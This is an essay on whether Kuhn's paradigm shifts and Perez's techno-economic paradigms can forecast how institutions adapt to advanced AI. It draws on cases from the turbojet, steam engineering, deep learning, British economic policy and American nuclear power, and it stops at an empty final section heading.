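# Paradigm shifts and technological revolutions as guides to how advanced AI will change institutions

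## Where the two frameworks come from and what they try to explain

The term "paradigm shift" comes from the literature on the history of science, and "technological revolution" comes from the literature on the economics of long-run growth. Writers on artificial intelligence borrow from both to explain when laws, agencies, firms and schools change in response to a technology that changes what people can do, and what they become. Earlier technologies raised the same question.

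An institution here is a lasting set of rules and organisations that shapes behaviour, such as labour law, a regulator, a school system or a central bank's mandate. Advanced AI means AI systems that do a wide range of skilled mental work, including research, with limited supervision. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, the innovation economist Carlota Perez (2009) gives an example of industry shaping institutions before AI. Government ministries in the 1960s ran on operations manuals and hierarchies modelled on those of big mass-production corporations. When corporations later reorganised around computers as flexible networks, the ministries followed slowly, and in 2009 they still had a long way to go.

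### Kuhn's cycle

The idea of a paradigm shift comes from Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) recalled how he came to it during a year at a research centre full of social scientists. They disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate, while astronomers, physicists and chemists hardly ever did. He attributed the difference to certain past achievements that natural scientists share and that give them, for a time, model problems and solutions. He called these achievements paradigms. Most people now use the word more broadly, to mean the shared examples, methods and standards from which a community learns what counts as a problem or a solution.

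An achievement becomes a paradigm when it is striking enough to draw a lasting group away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave that group plenty of problems to solve. One of Kuhn's examples is Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity. Before it, there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Afterwards, researchers could take the fundamentals for granted and study a few chosen effects in detail with special equipment. The theory only had to be better than its competitors to become a paradigm, and it never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

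Kuhn called work under a paradigm normal science and compared it to solving puzzles, because the solver expects an answer to exist and familiar methods to reach it. Eventually researchers find an anomaly, a result that should not happen if the paradigm is right and that they canneasily fit into it. The philosopher Karl Popper held that one reproducible anomaly should be enough to refute a theory. Kuhn answered that scientists would then have to reject every theory at all times, since none fits all the facts. In practice they set most anomalies aside. A crisis comes when anomalies persist in areas that everyday research depends on. Rival versions of the theory multiply, and researchers complain openly and start arguing about first principles. The crisis may end in a revolution, in which the community adopts an incompatible replacement and a new period of normal science begins.

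The chemistry of burning shows the whole sequence. Eighteenth-century chemists held that combustible bodies contain a substance, phlogiston, which they release as they burn. The theory explained, for instance, why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, since each metal was thought to be a different earth combined with the same phlogiston. Some metals, however, gain weight when roasted. A few Islamic chemists had known this long before, but it had troubled almost nobody, because most natural bodies lose weight in a fire and chemists did not always treat weight as a measure of how much matter was present. The weight gain became a problem as chemists came to use the balance routinely, learned to trap the gases that reactions give off, and accepted Newton's theory of gravitation, which implied that more weight meant more matter. Defenders of phlogiston adjusted the theory, suggesting,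 for example, that phlogiston might have negative weight. By the early 1770s, on Kuhn's reckoning, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. Antoine Lavoisier then explained combustion by oxygen, and few of his contemporaries took more than a decade to agree that his account fitted the facts better, though Joseph Priestley, one of the leading investigators of gases, never did.

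Kuhn drew conclusions about timing from this case and those of Copernicus and Einstein. With Lavoisier and Einstein, normal research broke down no more than a decade or two before the new theory appeared. Several seventeenth-century writers had already proposed that burning bodies absorb something from the air, and Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, but practitioners ignored both ideas because neither addressed a problem they recognised. Events outside a science could hasten the breakdown, as the demand for calendar reform did for Copernicus. Acceptance could take much longer: Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death, and Newton's work took more than fifty years to gain general acceptance, particularly on the Continent. The cycle therefore gives a range of roughly ten years to a hundred, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

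### Incommensurability, and what Kuhn thought of borrowers

Kuhn thought better theories take so long to win partly because rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. The word comes from geometry, where no unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* points out, one can still compare the two in many respects, and Kuhn insisted that he did not mean "impossible to compare".

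He meant, for one thing, that the two camps disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's readers rejected his dynamics because it did not explain the cause of attraction, which they thought it had to do. Once physicists had accepted Newton, they stopped asking about the cause for a long time. Lavoisier's success similarly led nineteenth-century chemists to stop asking why metals are alike, a question the phlogiston theory had answered. The camps also use the same words differently. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a planet in Ptolemy's astronomy is a star that wanders against the fixed stars, which excludes the Earth, while for Copernicus it is a satellite of the Sun, which includes the Earth. Kuhn went further and claimed that the two camps see different things when they look in the same direction, though he admitted that he could not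 explain in what sense this was true.

So neither camp can prove its case to the other, because each defends its paradigm by standards learned from that paradigm. The choice depends on persuasion, and there is no authority above the assent of the community concerned. Critics called this relativism. Kuhn replied in a 1969 postscript that later theories solve more puzzles, and solve them more accurately, so a neutral observer could tell the later theory from the earlier one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), philosophers still dispute whether any revolution in the strict Kuhnian sense has ever taken place.

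Kuhn took the word "revolution" from politics and defended the comparison at some length, so applying his idea to laws and agencies returns it to its source. He wrote that a political revolution starts when part of a community comes to feel that its institutions no longer cope with problems they helped to create. The revolutionaries want changes that the existing institutions forbid, so those institutions cannot settle the dispute, and for a while no institutions fully govern the society.

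Yet the enthusiasm of readers in other fields puzzled Kuhn. Historians of art, literature and politics had long written of settled traditions and sudden breaks, and he had borrowed the pattern from them. He had hoped to show how the sciences differ from other fields. They have few competing schools, they prize solving puzzles above other values, and the members of a scientific community are the only audience and the only judges of its work. He also set medicine, technology and law apart as fields that exist mainly to meet an outside social need. This is a serious obstacle to using his cycle to forecast how institutions will change. A labour ministry answers to employers, unions, courts and voters, who do not share a paradigm. To show that a ministry is in a Kuhnian crisis, one would first have to identify whose shared standards have failed.

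### Long waves and clusters of innovation

The idea of technological revolutions goes back to Nikolai Kondratiev, who founded an institute for the study of business conditions in Moscow in 1920. In the following years he argued that capitalist economies move in long waves as well as short cycles. The History of Economic Thought Website gives the length of the long waves as 45 to 60 years. Kondratiev did not settle on a cause for them. An abridged English translation of his main article appeared in 1935, when he was a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and in 1939 the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter named the waves after him in *Business Cycles*.

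Schumpeter attributed Kondratiev's waves to technological revolutions, in which clusters of innovations transform the economy. He distinguished innovation, the commercial introduction of a new product or method, from invention, which belongs to science and technology. Perez illustrates the clustering of innovations with television, which created a market for receivers and broadcasting equipment, gave work to many specialised suppliers, and changed advertising, film and music.

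Institutions had almost no place in this theory. Schumpeter put them, along with technology itself, outside the domain of economics. Perez writes in *From long waves to great surges* (2015) that he saw society and politics as affected by the waves but as explaining little about them. She and her collaborator, the British economist Christopher Freeman, thought this was a mistake. They suspected that an economy's upswings and downswings depend on how well its institutions match the new technologies, so a boom has to wait until the two fit. Their idea extended the theory of growth to cover institutional change.

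Perez later stopped using long waves. Schumpeter's dating put the 1920s in a downswing, but in the United States the decade brought a financial boom and high growth, and most of the technologies behind the prosperity after 1945 were already developing and beginning to spread. Instead of looking for waves in total output, she traced how each set of technologies spread through the economy and society, a process she called a great surge of development. Surges are harder to test than long waves, which economists can check against long series of statistics, because a surge is, in Perez's own description, a historical narrative. She also allows surges to last anywhere from under forty years to more than sixty, so the pattern can accommodate a good deal of evidence that might otherwise count against it.

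Other economists have studied far-reaching technologies without using the idea of waves or surges. Their concept of a general-purpose technology comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995). Many sectors use such a technology, which keeps improving and prompts further inventions in those sectors. The usual examples are steam engines, electricity and microelectronics. The benefits of these technologies can take years to appear. In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg 1994), each new general-purpose technology calls for investment in complementary inputs. Output grows slowly or even falls until enough of these inputs exist, and then growth picks up. Helpman and Trajtenberg suggest cautiously that the record of productivity during electrification may support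 this pattern. The delay somewhat resembles the one in Perez's account, but it can end without a financial crash or a political struggle.

### How the word "paradigm" reached economics

Kuhn acknowledged in his preface that he had said almost nothing about technology and had mentioned social and economic conditions only in passing. In 1982 the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi applied Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to engineering. He used "technical paradigm" to mean the unspoken agreement among the people who develop a technology about where to search next and what counts as an improvement. Microprocessor developers, for example, all expect chips to become smaller, faster and cheaper. Perez notes that in the 1950s and 1960s everyone expected cars and aeroplanes to become bigger and faster, and nobody was aiming at versatility.

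Perez was already working on a related idea at the scale of whole economies. In 1983 she called it a "technological style". A year later she renamed it "techno-economic paradigm", explaining in a footnote that she wanted to connect it with Dosi's term. The word "paradigm" therefore came to her from Kuhn through Dosi. She used the new term for the best-practice common sense about inputs, methods and organisation that develops around a cluster of new technologies and that engineers, managers, bankers and eventually consumers come to share.

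Perez's use of "paradigm" keeps some of Kuhn's meaning. In both accounts, people absorb a paradigm through practice and then stop noticing it, and it makes them good at one kind of work but slow to see the merits of another. Perez writes of societies that adapt so thoroughly to one technological revolution that they obstruct the next. The accounts differ on how a new paradigm replaces an old one. In Kuhn's, only the scientists themselves decide between the two, whereas in Perez's, competition rewards firms that adopt the new methods and threatens the rest with ruin. Anomalies play little part in Perez's account. Firms switch when an old set of technologies runs out of profitable improvements and a cheap new input, such as oil or the microchip, makes another set more attractive.

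That difference matters for institutions because most public bodies face no such competition. Perez concludes that they typically trail firms by twenty to thirty years and copy them only when political pressure to be effective forces them to. Kuhn's theory provides no basis for that figure or mechanism. The shared word "paradigm" makes the two theories look more closely related than they are, and a historical case that supports one may not support the other.

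These ideas have led to four positions on AI. Followers of Kuhn expect officials and professions to defend their ruling ideas until failures they cannot explain away cause a crisis, and then to adopt rules that the old guard would not have recognised as a solution. Followers of Perez expect institutions to be rebuilt mainly after a financial bubble collapses, and to be modelled on the methods that work best with the new technology. Gradualists treat AI as another general-purpose technology and expect institutions to adjust piece by piece over decades, as firms build up the skills, equipment and routines that make it useful. Others think AI differs from every earlier technology because it can do the research and skilled judgement that those technologies left to people, so they think past delays are no guide to how long institutions will take to adapt to AI.

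## Kuhn's account applied to engineering

Engineers resemble Kuhn's scientists in their training and shared methods, but they also have customers. Their history therefore shows how much of Kuhn's cycle holds when people outside the profession influence its decisions.

### The turbojet

The historian Edward Constant made the best-known attempt to apply Kuhn's ideas to engineering in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). Before the jet engine, piston engines turning propellers powered nearly all aeroplanes, and they worked well. Meher-Homji reports in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* that the power of aircraft piston engines grew tenfold between 1925 and 1945, from under 350 horsepower to over 3,500. He classes this growth as "normal technology" because it came from steady refinement without any change of principle.

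Meanwhile, aerodynamic theory improved. It implied that a properly streamlined aircraft would meet much less drag and could fly far faster than the aircraft of the 1920s, but that propellers would lose efficiency at such speeds. A propeller's tips move faster than the aircraft, because they spin as well as travel forward, and they become less efficient as they near the speed of sound. Flying higher, in thinner air, did not avoid the difficulty. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) explains that piston engines had trouble drawing in enough oxygen at high altitude, even with superchargers, and that propellers had less "bite". So the standard engine would fail at speeds and heights that no aircraft in service had yet reached.

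Constant called a failure of this kind a presumptive anomaly. It exists when science implies that the current technology will work badly under some future conditions, or that a radically different one would work much better. Kuhn's anomalies, by contrast, are results that somebody has already obtained. Constant also distinguished presumptive anomalies from functional failure, in which a technology breaks down in use.

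A few people acted on the prediction. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force pilot, and Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, each concluded that the propeller had to be replaced. According to Arthur, both turned a general worry into a list of requirements. Whittle wanted a light, efficient power unit that could cope with thin air and, if possible, do without a propeller. In 1929 he considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a piston engine driving a fan inside a duct. Then he realised that a turbine could replace the piston engine in the ducted design and that the exhaust would push the aircraft along. Every element already existed in some other machine. Constant nevertheless rejected both the idea that the turbojet was just a new combination of old ideas and the idea that it took a unique genius.

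The British authorities were unimpressed, and Meher-Homji thinks their opposition delayed the work by years. They had some reason for doubt, because Whittle's design needed a compressor that raised the air pressure fourfold when existing ones managed two and a half times, and fuel that burned ten times as intensely as in the best boilers. He found money in 1935 through Lancelot Whyte, who looked for projects that ordinary investment firms thought too speculative. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Whyte's memory of Whittle saying that "reciprocating engines are exhausted". The first jet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, flew in Germany on 27 August 1939 with von Ohain's engine. It was only later, during the war, that some piston-engined fighters flew fast enough to run into serious and sometimes fatal trouble as the air around them neared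 the speed of sound.

In Kuhn's cycle, people must feel a failure before change occurs, but here a trusted theory prompted the change instead. Only a handful of people moved early, though, and, as Meher-Homji notes, no major engine manufacturer in Britain or Germany started the work. Most of the profession followed once engines ran, by which time rearmament had made governments willing to pay. The early movers could also rely on aerodynamics, and few institutions have a theory that predicts their own failure so reliably. A labour ministry given a forecast of mass unemployment, for example, can find economists who dispute it.

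The new kind of engine did not put new organisations in charge of the industry either. The government told Whittle's company, Power Jets, to stop building engines and concentrate on research, and the older manufacturers took over. Curtiss-Wright, once the greatest American maker of aero-engines, resisted jets until the 1950s and shrank to a subcontractor. *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani, 2024) reconstructs how Rolls-Royce, by contrast, carried its skills from piston engines into three successive kinds of jet engine.

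### Dosi's paradigms and trajectories

Constant explained one revolution, whereas Dosi, whose "technical paradigm" later influenced Perez, wanted a general theory of where technologies come from. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, rejected the two explanations economists had. Under demand-pull, the market signals what people want and firms pick a suitable technology from the options. But people have wanted to fly faster or compute more cheaply for a long time, so demand cannot explain why engineers found a particular solution at a particular date. Under technology-push, science supplies the new technology and economic activity hardly matters. Dosi objected that science alone cannot explain the solution either, because it opens more possibilities than anyone develops.

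His alternative was that engineers work within a technological paradigm, a pattern for solving selected problems with selected scientific principles and materials. In semiconductors, the problem is to switch and amplify electrical signals, the principles come from the physics of solids, and the main material is silicon. The paradigm also fixes which trade-offs engineers accept, such as between speed and heat, and it keeps their effort and imagination away from other directions.

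A technological trajectory is the path that ordinary problem-solving takes within a paradigm. The paradigm determines which qualities matter, such as power, weight and fuel consumption for an aircraft engine. If these qualities are the axes of a space, the trajectory is the line that successive designs trace through it. The tenfold rise in piston power is one example. Because each design builds on the one before, a firm that is ahead tends to stay ahead, but a firm that changes paradigm has to start again near the beginning, which helps explain Curtiss-Wright's reluctance.

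At first, several candidate paradigms compete, and nobody can compare them well because none has a track record. Firms ask whether a candidate is feasible, whether its products would sell at a profit, and whether it would save labour. Institutions also influence the choice, through the interests of established companies and through public agencies, especially military ones. American military and space programmes, for example, paid for research on early semiconductors and bought the products at prices that civilian customers would have refused. Once a paradigm is established, the market chooses among the products that firms develop within it.

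In Dosi's theory, institutions are mainly causes. They help determine which technology a society gets, and they have the most influence before the trajectory is established. This is useful for thinking about AI, where a government that waits to see how the technology develops will have fewer options. The theory is less useful for forecasting. Dosi conceded that he offered little empirical support, and a paradigm is hard to identify until engineers have followed its trajectory for some time.

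### Low-pressure and high-pressure steam

In steam engineering, two ways of working lasted side by side for decades. James Watt's engine used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure and condensed it in a separate vessel, so that the resulting vacuum did much of the work. The later engine took in steam at high pressure, shut the valve early in the stroke, and let the expanding steam push the piston the rest of the way. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that Watt's type burned 10 to 15 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the first half of the nineteenth century, while high-pressure engines burned about 5 by 1850.

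Engineers who pumped water out of mines in Cornwall took the lead. From 1811 they regularly published the performance of their engines so that each could learn from the others' designs, a practice Nuvolari calls collective invention. Although the results were known elsewhere, Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, found that other regions, notably the textile county of Lancashire, continued to prefer Watt's engine until at least the late 1840s.

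A Kuhnian explanation is that Lancashire's engineers had learned their trade on Watt's engine and could not take the alternative seriously. Some contemporaries thought so, including the engineering writer N. P. Burgh, who complained in 1871 that the textile districts had been complacent about new steam technology. Watt had opposed high pressure as dangerous, and boilers did explode.

However, the two regions also faced different costs. Cornwall had no coal of its own and shipped it in from Wales, while Lancashire's mills stood on or near coalfields, so saving fuel was worth much more to a Cornish mine. Spinning machinery also needed smooth, regular motion, which is harder to get from steam that pushes less and less as it expands, whereas a mine pump tolerates an uneven stroke. High pressure also didn't always save fuel. The high-pressure engines the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick built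 around 1800 had no condenser, which made them compact and cheap to install, but they burned about 25 per cent more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*.

Resistance to the idea probably delayed adoption somewhat, but we cannot tell how much from the delay alone. We would need evidence that some mill owners kept the old engine when the new one would have been cheaper. The same problem arises when a profession is slow to adopt AI, because a hospital or law firm may be clinging to old ideas or may have correctly judged that the tool is not yet worth its cost.

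### The philosophers' objections

By the early 1980s, enough historians had borrowed from Kuhn that philosophers were examining the results. The philosopher and historian Rachel Laudan edited a volume on the subject, *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* (1984), in which Gary Gutting discussed Constant's book at length. Gutting thought the comparison with science was worth making, but he was wary of analogies that kept little of Kuhn's account beyond its vocabulary.

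His main objection is that only scientists judge a theory, while most of the people who judge an artefact are not engineers. They judge it by whether it does its job and what it costs. An airline can compare fuel bills without sharing the designer's paradigm. Buyers can also compare the old artefact with the new one directly, because both serve a purpose that people recognised before the new one existed. They can test two engines by pumping water from the same mine, whereas supporters of rival theories of burning may disagree about what such a theory should explain.

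This removes most of the incommensurability, though perhaps not all. The first jets were faster than piston-engined aircraft but burned much more fuel, so which was better depended on whether the customer valued speed or range. Customers can settle that sort of disagreement by paying for what they want, but Priestley and Lavoisier had no similar way to settle theirs.

Constant, in his own chapter, defended his model as a tool for historians and did not claim it was a finished theory. He also emphasised that engineering communities form a hierarchy, from whole systems down to components. Kuhn's scientific communities are flatter. A revolution in engineering can therefore change one level completely while the levels below it carry on much as before. Whittle, for example, replaced the principle of the aircraft engine, but Arthur notes that Whittle solved most of the resulting problems, such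 as overheated combustion chambers, by extending standard engineering.

Two of Kuhn's claims therefore hold up in engineering: shared training directs engineers towards some solutions and blinds them to others, and the people who break with a paradigm often come from outside the firms that rely on it. But an engineering paradigm can change without a crisis, and proof is much easier to get than in Kuhn's science. So we should expect an institution to behave more like an engine-maker if the public can easily measure its performance, and more like a Kuhnian science if its members define their own success.

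### The move to deep learning and large models

Kuhn's account applies almost literally to AI research, because its members form a community with shared examples, training and standards of success. In most computer vision work until about 2012, researchers designed features by hand, such as ways of describing edges and corners, and fed them into a fairly simple learning program. A minority preferred deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns features from the data. Neural networks were an old idea that most of the field had repeatedly put aside.

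In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, which asked programs to label photographs. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and it made an error if none was right. Their error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the next best team. Within about two years nearly all the leading entrants used deep networks. Error rates under the old approach were still falling slowly, but researchers switched because the contest measured both approaches the same way, much as one would expect from Gutting's objection.

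A dispute about statistical models of language came closer to Kuhn's incommensurability. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 2011 that a model which merely matches the data explains nothing about language, however accurate it is. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied that accurate prediction is a large part of what science is for. No contest could settle their disagreement, because it was about what should count as success. Engineers built translation software without resolving it.

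The next change was from building a separate system for each task to training one very large general model. Something like a presumptive anomaly played a part. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as the computation spent on training rises. In their fit, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation, so ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. That gave laboratories a reason to build much bigger models before smaller ones had stopped improving. Unlike in Constant's case, the evidence was a curve fitted to experiments, with no underlying theory to predict how far it would extend. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable parameters, followed the same year and could attempt many tasks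 after seeing a few examples in its instructions.

Work since then has looked much like normal science. In 2022, for instance, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that laboratories had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They improved the existing recipe without questioning its basic approach.

### What the shift did to research institutions

The Toronto group trained its 2012 network on two graphics cards made for video games. University laboratories could afford such cards, but they could not keep up as training runs grew. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004, and industry hiring of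 AI faculty had risen about eightfold since 2006.

Later figures support this. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, although the data cover only part of the world's stock. Universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers than any other kind of institution, according to the AI Index.

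Governments responded by trying to give academics shared equipment. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, more than eleven years after the ImageNet result. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, went into full operation in 2025 with about 5,400 specialised chips. The company xAI already had a cluster of about 200,000 by then.

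Kuhn's account predicts the change in methods far better than it predicts this change in institutions. Researchers moved to companies mainly because the new methods needed expensive equipment, which companies owned. In principle, a paradigm that ran on cheap machines could have replaced the old one just as completely while researchers stayed in universities.

The move has also weakened the research community's ability to inspect its own results, which Kuhn took for granted. The Toronto group described its network in enough detail for rivals to build on it in the next year's contest. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computation used, citing competition and safety. Outside researchers could therefore test the model but could not repeat the work.

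## Kuhn's account applied to government policy

Kuhn had doubts about people who borrowed his ideas, but the political scientist Peter Hall applied Kuhn's cycle to government policy in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993). The article is still the usual starting point for Kuhnian accounts of policy.

Hall thought that most policy changes happen when civil servants notice that a policy works badly and revise it, with little interference from parties or interest groups. But he thought the largest changes did not happen this way, and he was arguing with colleagues who believed that states learn mainly through their own officials.

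### Three orders of change

Hall's policy paradigm is the framework of ideas within which officials and ministers work. It defines the goals of a policy, the instruments they may use, and the nature of the problems they think they are solving. It influences them strongly because it is built into the vocabulary they use every day, so they rarely examine it as a whole.

Hall separated a policy into its goals, its instruments and the settings of those instruments in order to sort changes by size. If the goal is to relieve poverty in old age, the instrument might be a state pension and the setting would be the amount it pays. First-order change alters only the settings, as when a government raises the pension. Second-order change alters the instruments but keeps the goals, as when a government replaces the pension with compulsory savings accounts. Third-order change alters the goals or their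 ranking, along with the instruments and settings. A government would make a third-order change if it decided that families, not the state, should support the old.

Hall compared adjusting a policy's settings and instruments to normal science, and changing its goals to a revolution. He inferred that a series of adjustments does not add up to a change of goals. He also thought policy paradigms were incommensurable, so supporters of rival paradigms often cannot agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. Politicians then have to choose which experts to believe, and the outcome depends partly on who holds office and what resources each side has.

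Hall therefore expected policy paradigms to change in a sequence. Anomalies accumulate, and officials stretch the old ideas to cover them. Their experiments fail in public, the experts responsible lose authority, and the argument spreads beyond the government. The sequence ends when supporters of a new paradigm gain office and rewrite the ministries' routines.

### Britain from 1970 to 1989

After the Second World War, British governments followed a version of John Maynard Keynes's economics. They regarded the private economy as unstable and changed taxes and public spending to steady it, chiefly to keep unemployment low. The Treasury, the finance ministry, adjusted these every year in the budget. Its officials controlled the forecasts and advice that ministers received, and they mostly ignored outside lobbying.

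Officials also designed occasional changes to the instruments of policy, while the goals stayed the same. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced direct limits on bank lending with a system that relied on interest rates. The money supply rose by 60 per cent in 1972–73, and the authorities brought back direct limits. Public spending in 1974–75 rose by £4.9 billion more than published plans could explain, and in 1976 the Treasury introduced spending limits in pounds. It had previously planned spending by the volume of goods and services.

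The anomaly was stagflation, in which prices and unemployment rise while the economy stagnates. Keynesian policy relied on the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which inflation and unemployment move in opposite directions. In the 1970s they rose together, and the Treasury's forecasts went wrong. In 1973 ministers who had badly underestimated inflation agreed to pay deals that rose with the cost of living, which pushed inflation up further. The Treasury supported higher company taxes in March 1974, then had to offset them with emergency relief that autumn because it had misjudged the effect of higher oil prices on business. In 1976 a clumsy attempt to lower the pound's value started a run on the currency, which ended with a loan from the International Monetary Fund and deep spending cuts.

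Governments tried to repair the paradigm from within. In 1972–73 and again in 1975–77 they imposed incomes policies, which limited rises in wages and prices. But Keynesian policy had appealed largely because it let a government manage the whole economy without interfering in individual pay. Years of bargaining with the unions weakened the authority of both the government and Keynesian economics. In 1976 the Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party's conference that Britain could no longer spend its way out of recession.

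The Treasury's standing fell at the same time. Members of Parliament forced it to publish details of its secret economic model, which helped outsiders produce their own analyses. In 1977 Callaghan overruled the Treasury in favour of the Bank of England on several important questions. Banks and brokers in the City of London, Britain's financial district, expanded their research departments, new institutes opened, and newspapers argued about economic theory.

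Monetarism gained most from this argument. Monetarists held that excessive growth in the money supply causes inflation, that the private economy is stable if governments leave it alone, and that unemployment settles at a "natural rate" which public spending cannot change. The theory had considerable support among American economists but little among British ones. Margaret Thatcher and a few Conservative allies took it up from 1975, partly because it gave them new arguments for things they already wanted to do, such as cutting public spending and weakening the unions. The Conservatives won the election of May 1979, although Hall thinks the collapse of incomes policy the previous winter helped them more than monetarism did.

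In office, Thatcher filled the cabinet's economic committees with supporters of monetarism, appointed an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser, and promoted sympathetic civil servants. Inflation replaced unemployment as the main concern. Her government abolished incomes policies, exchange controls and direct limits on lending. Hall judges that the working routines of the Treasury and the Bank had shifted decisively by 1982.

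The sequence resembles Kuhn's except at its most important step. Kuhn's revolutions end when a profession changes its mind, but most government economists were still almost as Keynesian in 1979 as they had been in 1970. Politicians and journalists overruled them, so policy changed faster than expert opinion. Politicians chose the new doctrine partly for its electoral appeal.

Hall also compares Thatcher with Edward Heath, who won the 1970 election for the Conservatives on similar promises to cut taxes and reduce the role of the state. When unemployment rose, Heath went back to spending. Thatcher faced a deeper recession but kept to her policies. Hall argues that she could refuse demands for rescue because she had a worked-out theory, while Heath had only a list of promises. He concedes that she had also learned from watching Heath fail, so the comparison cannot show how much the theory contributed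 by itself.

### American nuclear power

Britain's change of economic policy did not involve a new technology, but the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied several technologies, most fully civil nuclear power. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Jones and Baumgartner 2010, first published in 1993) describes what they call a policy monopoly, in which a small group of institutions makes the decisions on a subject and keeps others out. An attractive idea, such as progress or national independence, justifies the arrangement, and the insiders usually argue that the questions are too technical for anyone else.

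Nuclear power had such a monopoly from the start. *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985) describes how a 1954 law created a private nuclear industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive control of legislation on the subject. According to an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (1982), the committee worked so closely with the Commission that many basic decisions were made in closed meetings and reached the public only as announcements.

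In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book, Baumgartner and Jones wrote that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later were just as convinced that it was dangerous. They traced such reversals using records that anyone can check. They counted magazine articles listed in the Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature, sorted them by whether they favoured the industry, and counted congressional hearings. According to Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson in *Studying Policy Dynamics*, the original project covered nine issues in this way. Coverage shows how much attention an issue receives and whether that attention is favourable, while hearings show which politicians claim a say in it.

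These measures capture public debate better than private opinion. In mid-1970s polls, more Americans still favoured building nuclear plants than opposed it, so the claim about what Americans believed is too strong. The theory requires only the weaker claim that different people were paying attention and hearing different arguments.

The challenge to the Atomic Energy Commission began with its own experts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes how citizen groups at licensing hearings lacked respectable technical support for their fear of a major accident, so they focused instead on the radiation that plants release in normal operation. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the Commission's Livermore laboratory, had been making that case since 1969, and in 1971 the Commission retreated and proposed tighter limits. The same year, a federal appeals court ordered it to weigh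 environmental harm when licensing plants.

Benson (2022) dates the change independently in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, using measures of regulation. New requirements began to multiply around 1970, and licences to build and run reactors started to take longer to obtain. From the 1970s, more liberal states were also more inclined to intervene in federal licensing cases. In a law that took effect in 1975, Congress abolished the Commission and gave responsibility for safety to a new regulator. It dissolved the Joint Committee in 1977.

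The worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power happened at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. It hardened opinion against nuclear power, but it cannot explain the end of the monopoly, because the closed group had lost control several years earlier. That loss of control does not fully explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, since growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973 and construction costs rose.

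### How punctuated equilibrium differs from Hall's model

Baumgartner and Jones called their model punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability interrupted by short bursts of change. They attribute the stability to negative feedback, which shrinks a disturbance, as when one group's gain provokes others to resist it. They attribute the bursts to positive feedback, which makes a disturbance grow. For example, a critical article interests a congressional committee, the committee's hearing produces more critical articles, and these interest a court or a state government.

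In their account, policy can change without an anomaly of Hall's kind and without anyone converting. Reactors had always released some radiation, and what changed was who was looking at it and what they thought it meant. Opponents of nuclear power didn't have to persuade the Commission, because they could take their case to a court, a state or another committee. They had no rival doctrine of energy policy to match Thatcher's monetarism, and needed only a different idea of what was at stake, such as safety instead of cheap power.

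The models also disagree about whether large changes have special causes. Hall thought they do. Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, found that the sizes of budget changes are distributed similarly at three levels of aggregation, which suggests that one process produces both the small adjustments and the occasional upheavals. If so, nobody should expect a distinctive warning before a big change. Budgets are an imperfect test, though, because a government can change its goals long before it moves much spending.

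*Nuclear Energy* (2006), a paper from a Norwegian climate research institute, applied the model to fifty years of British nuclear policy. It found some support for the claim that an issue's image and the institutions in charge of it together produce stability and change, but it also identified weaknesses in the model. One limit is clear from the history of energy, where oil prices and wars can change policy without anyone first redefining the issue.

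### Large change by small steps

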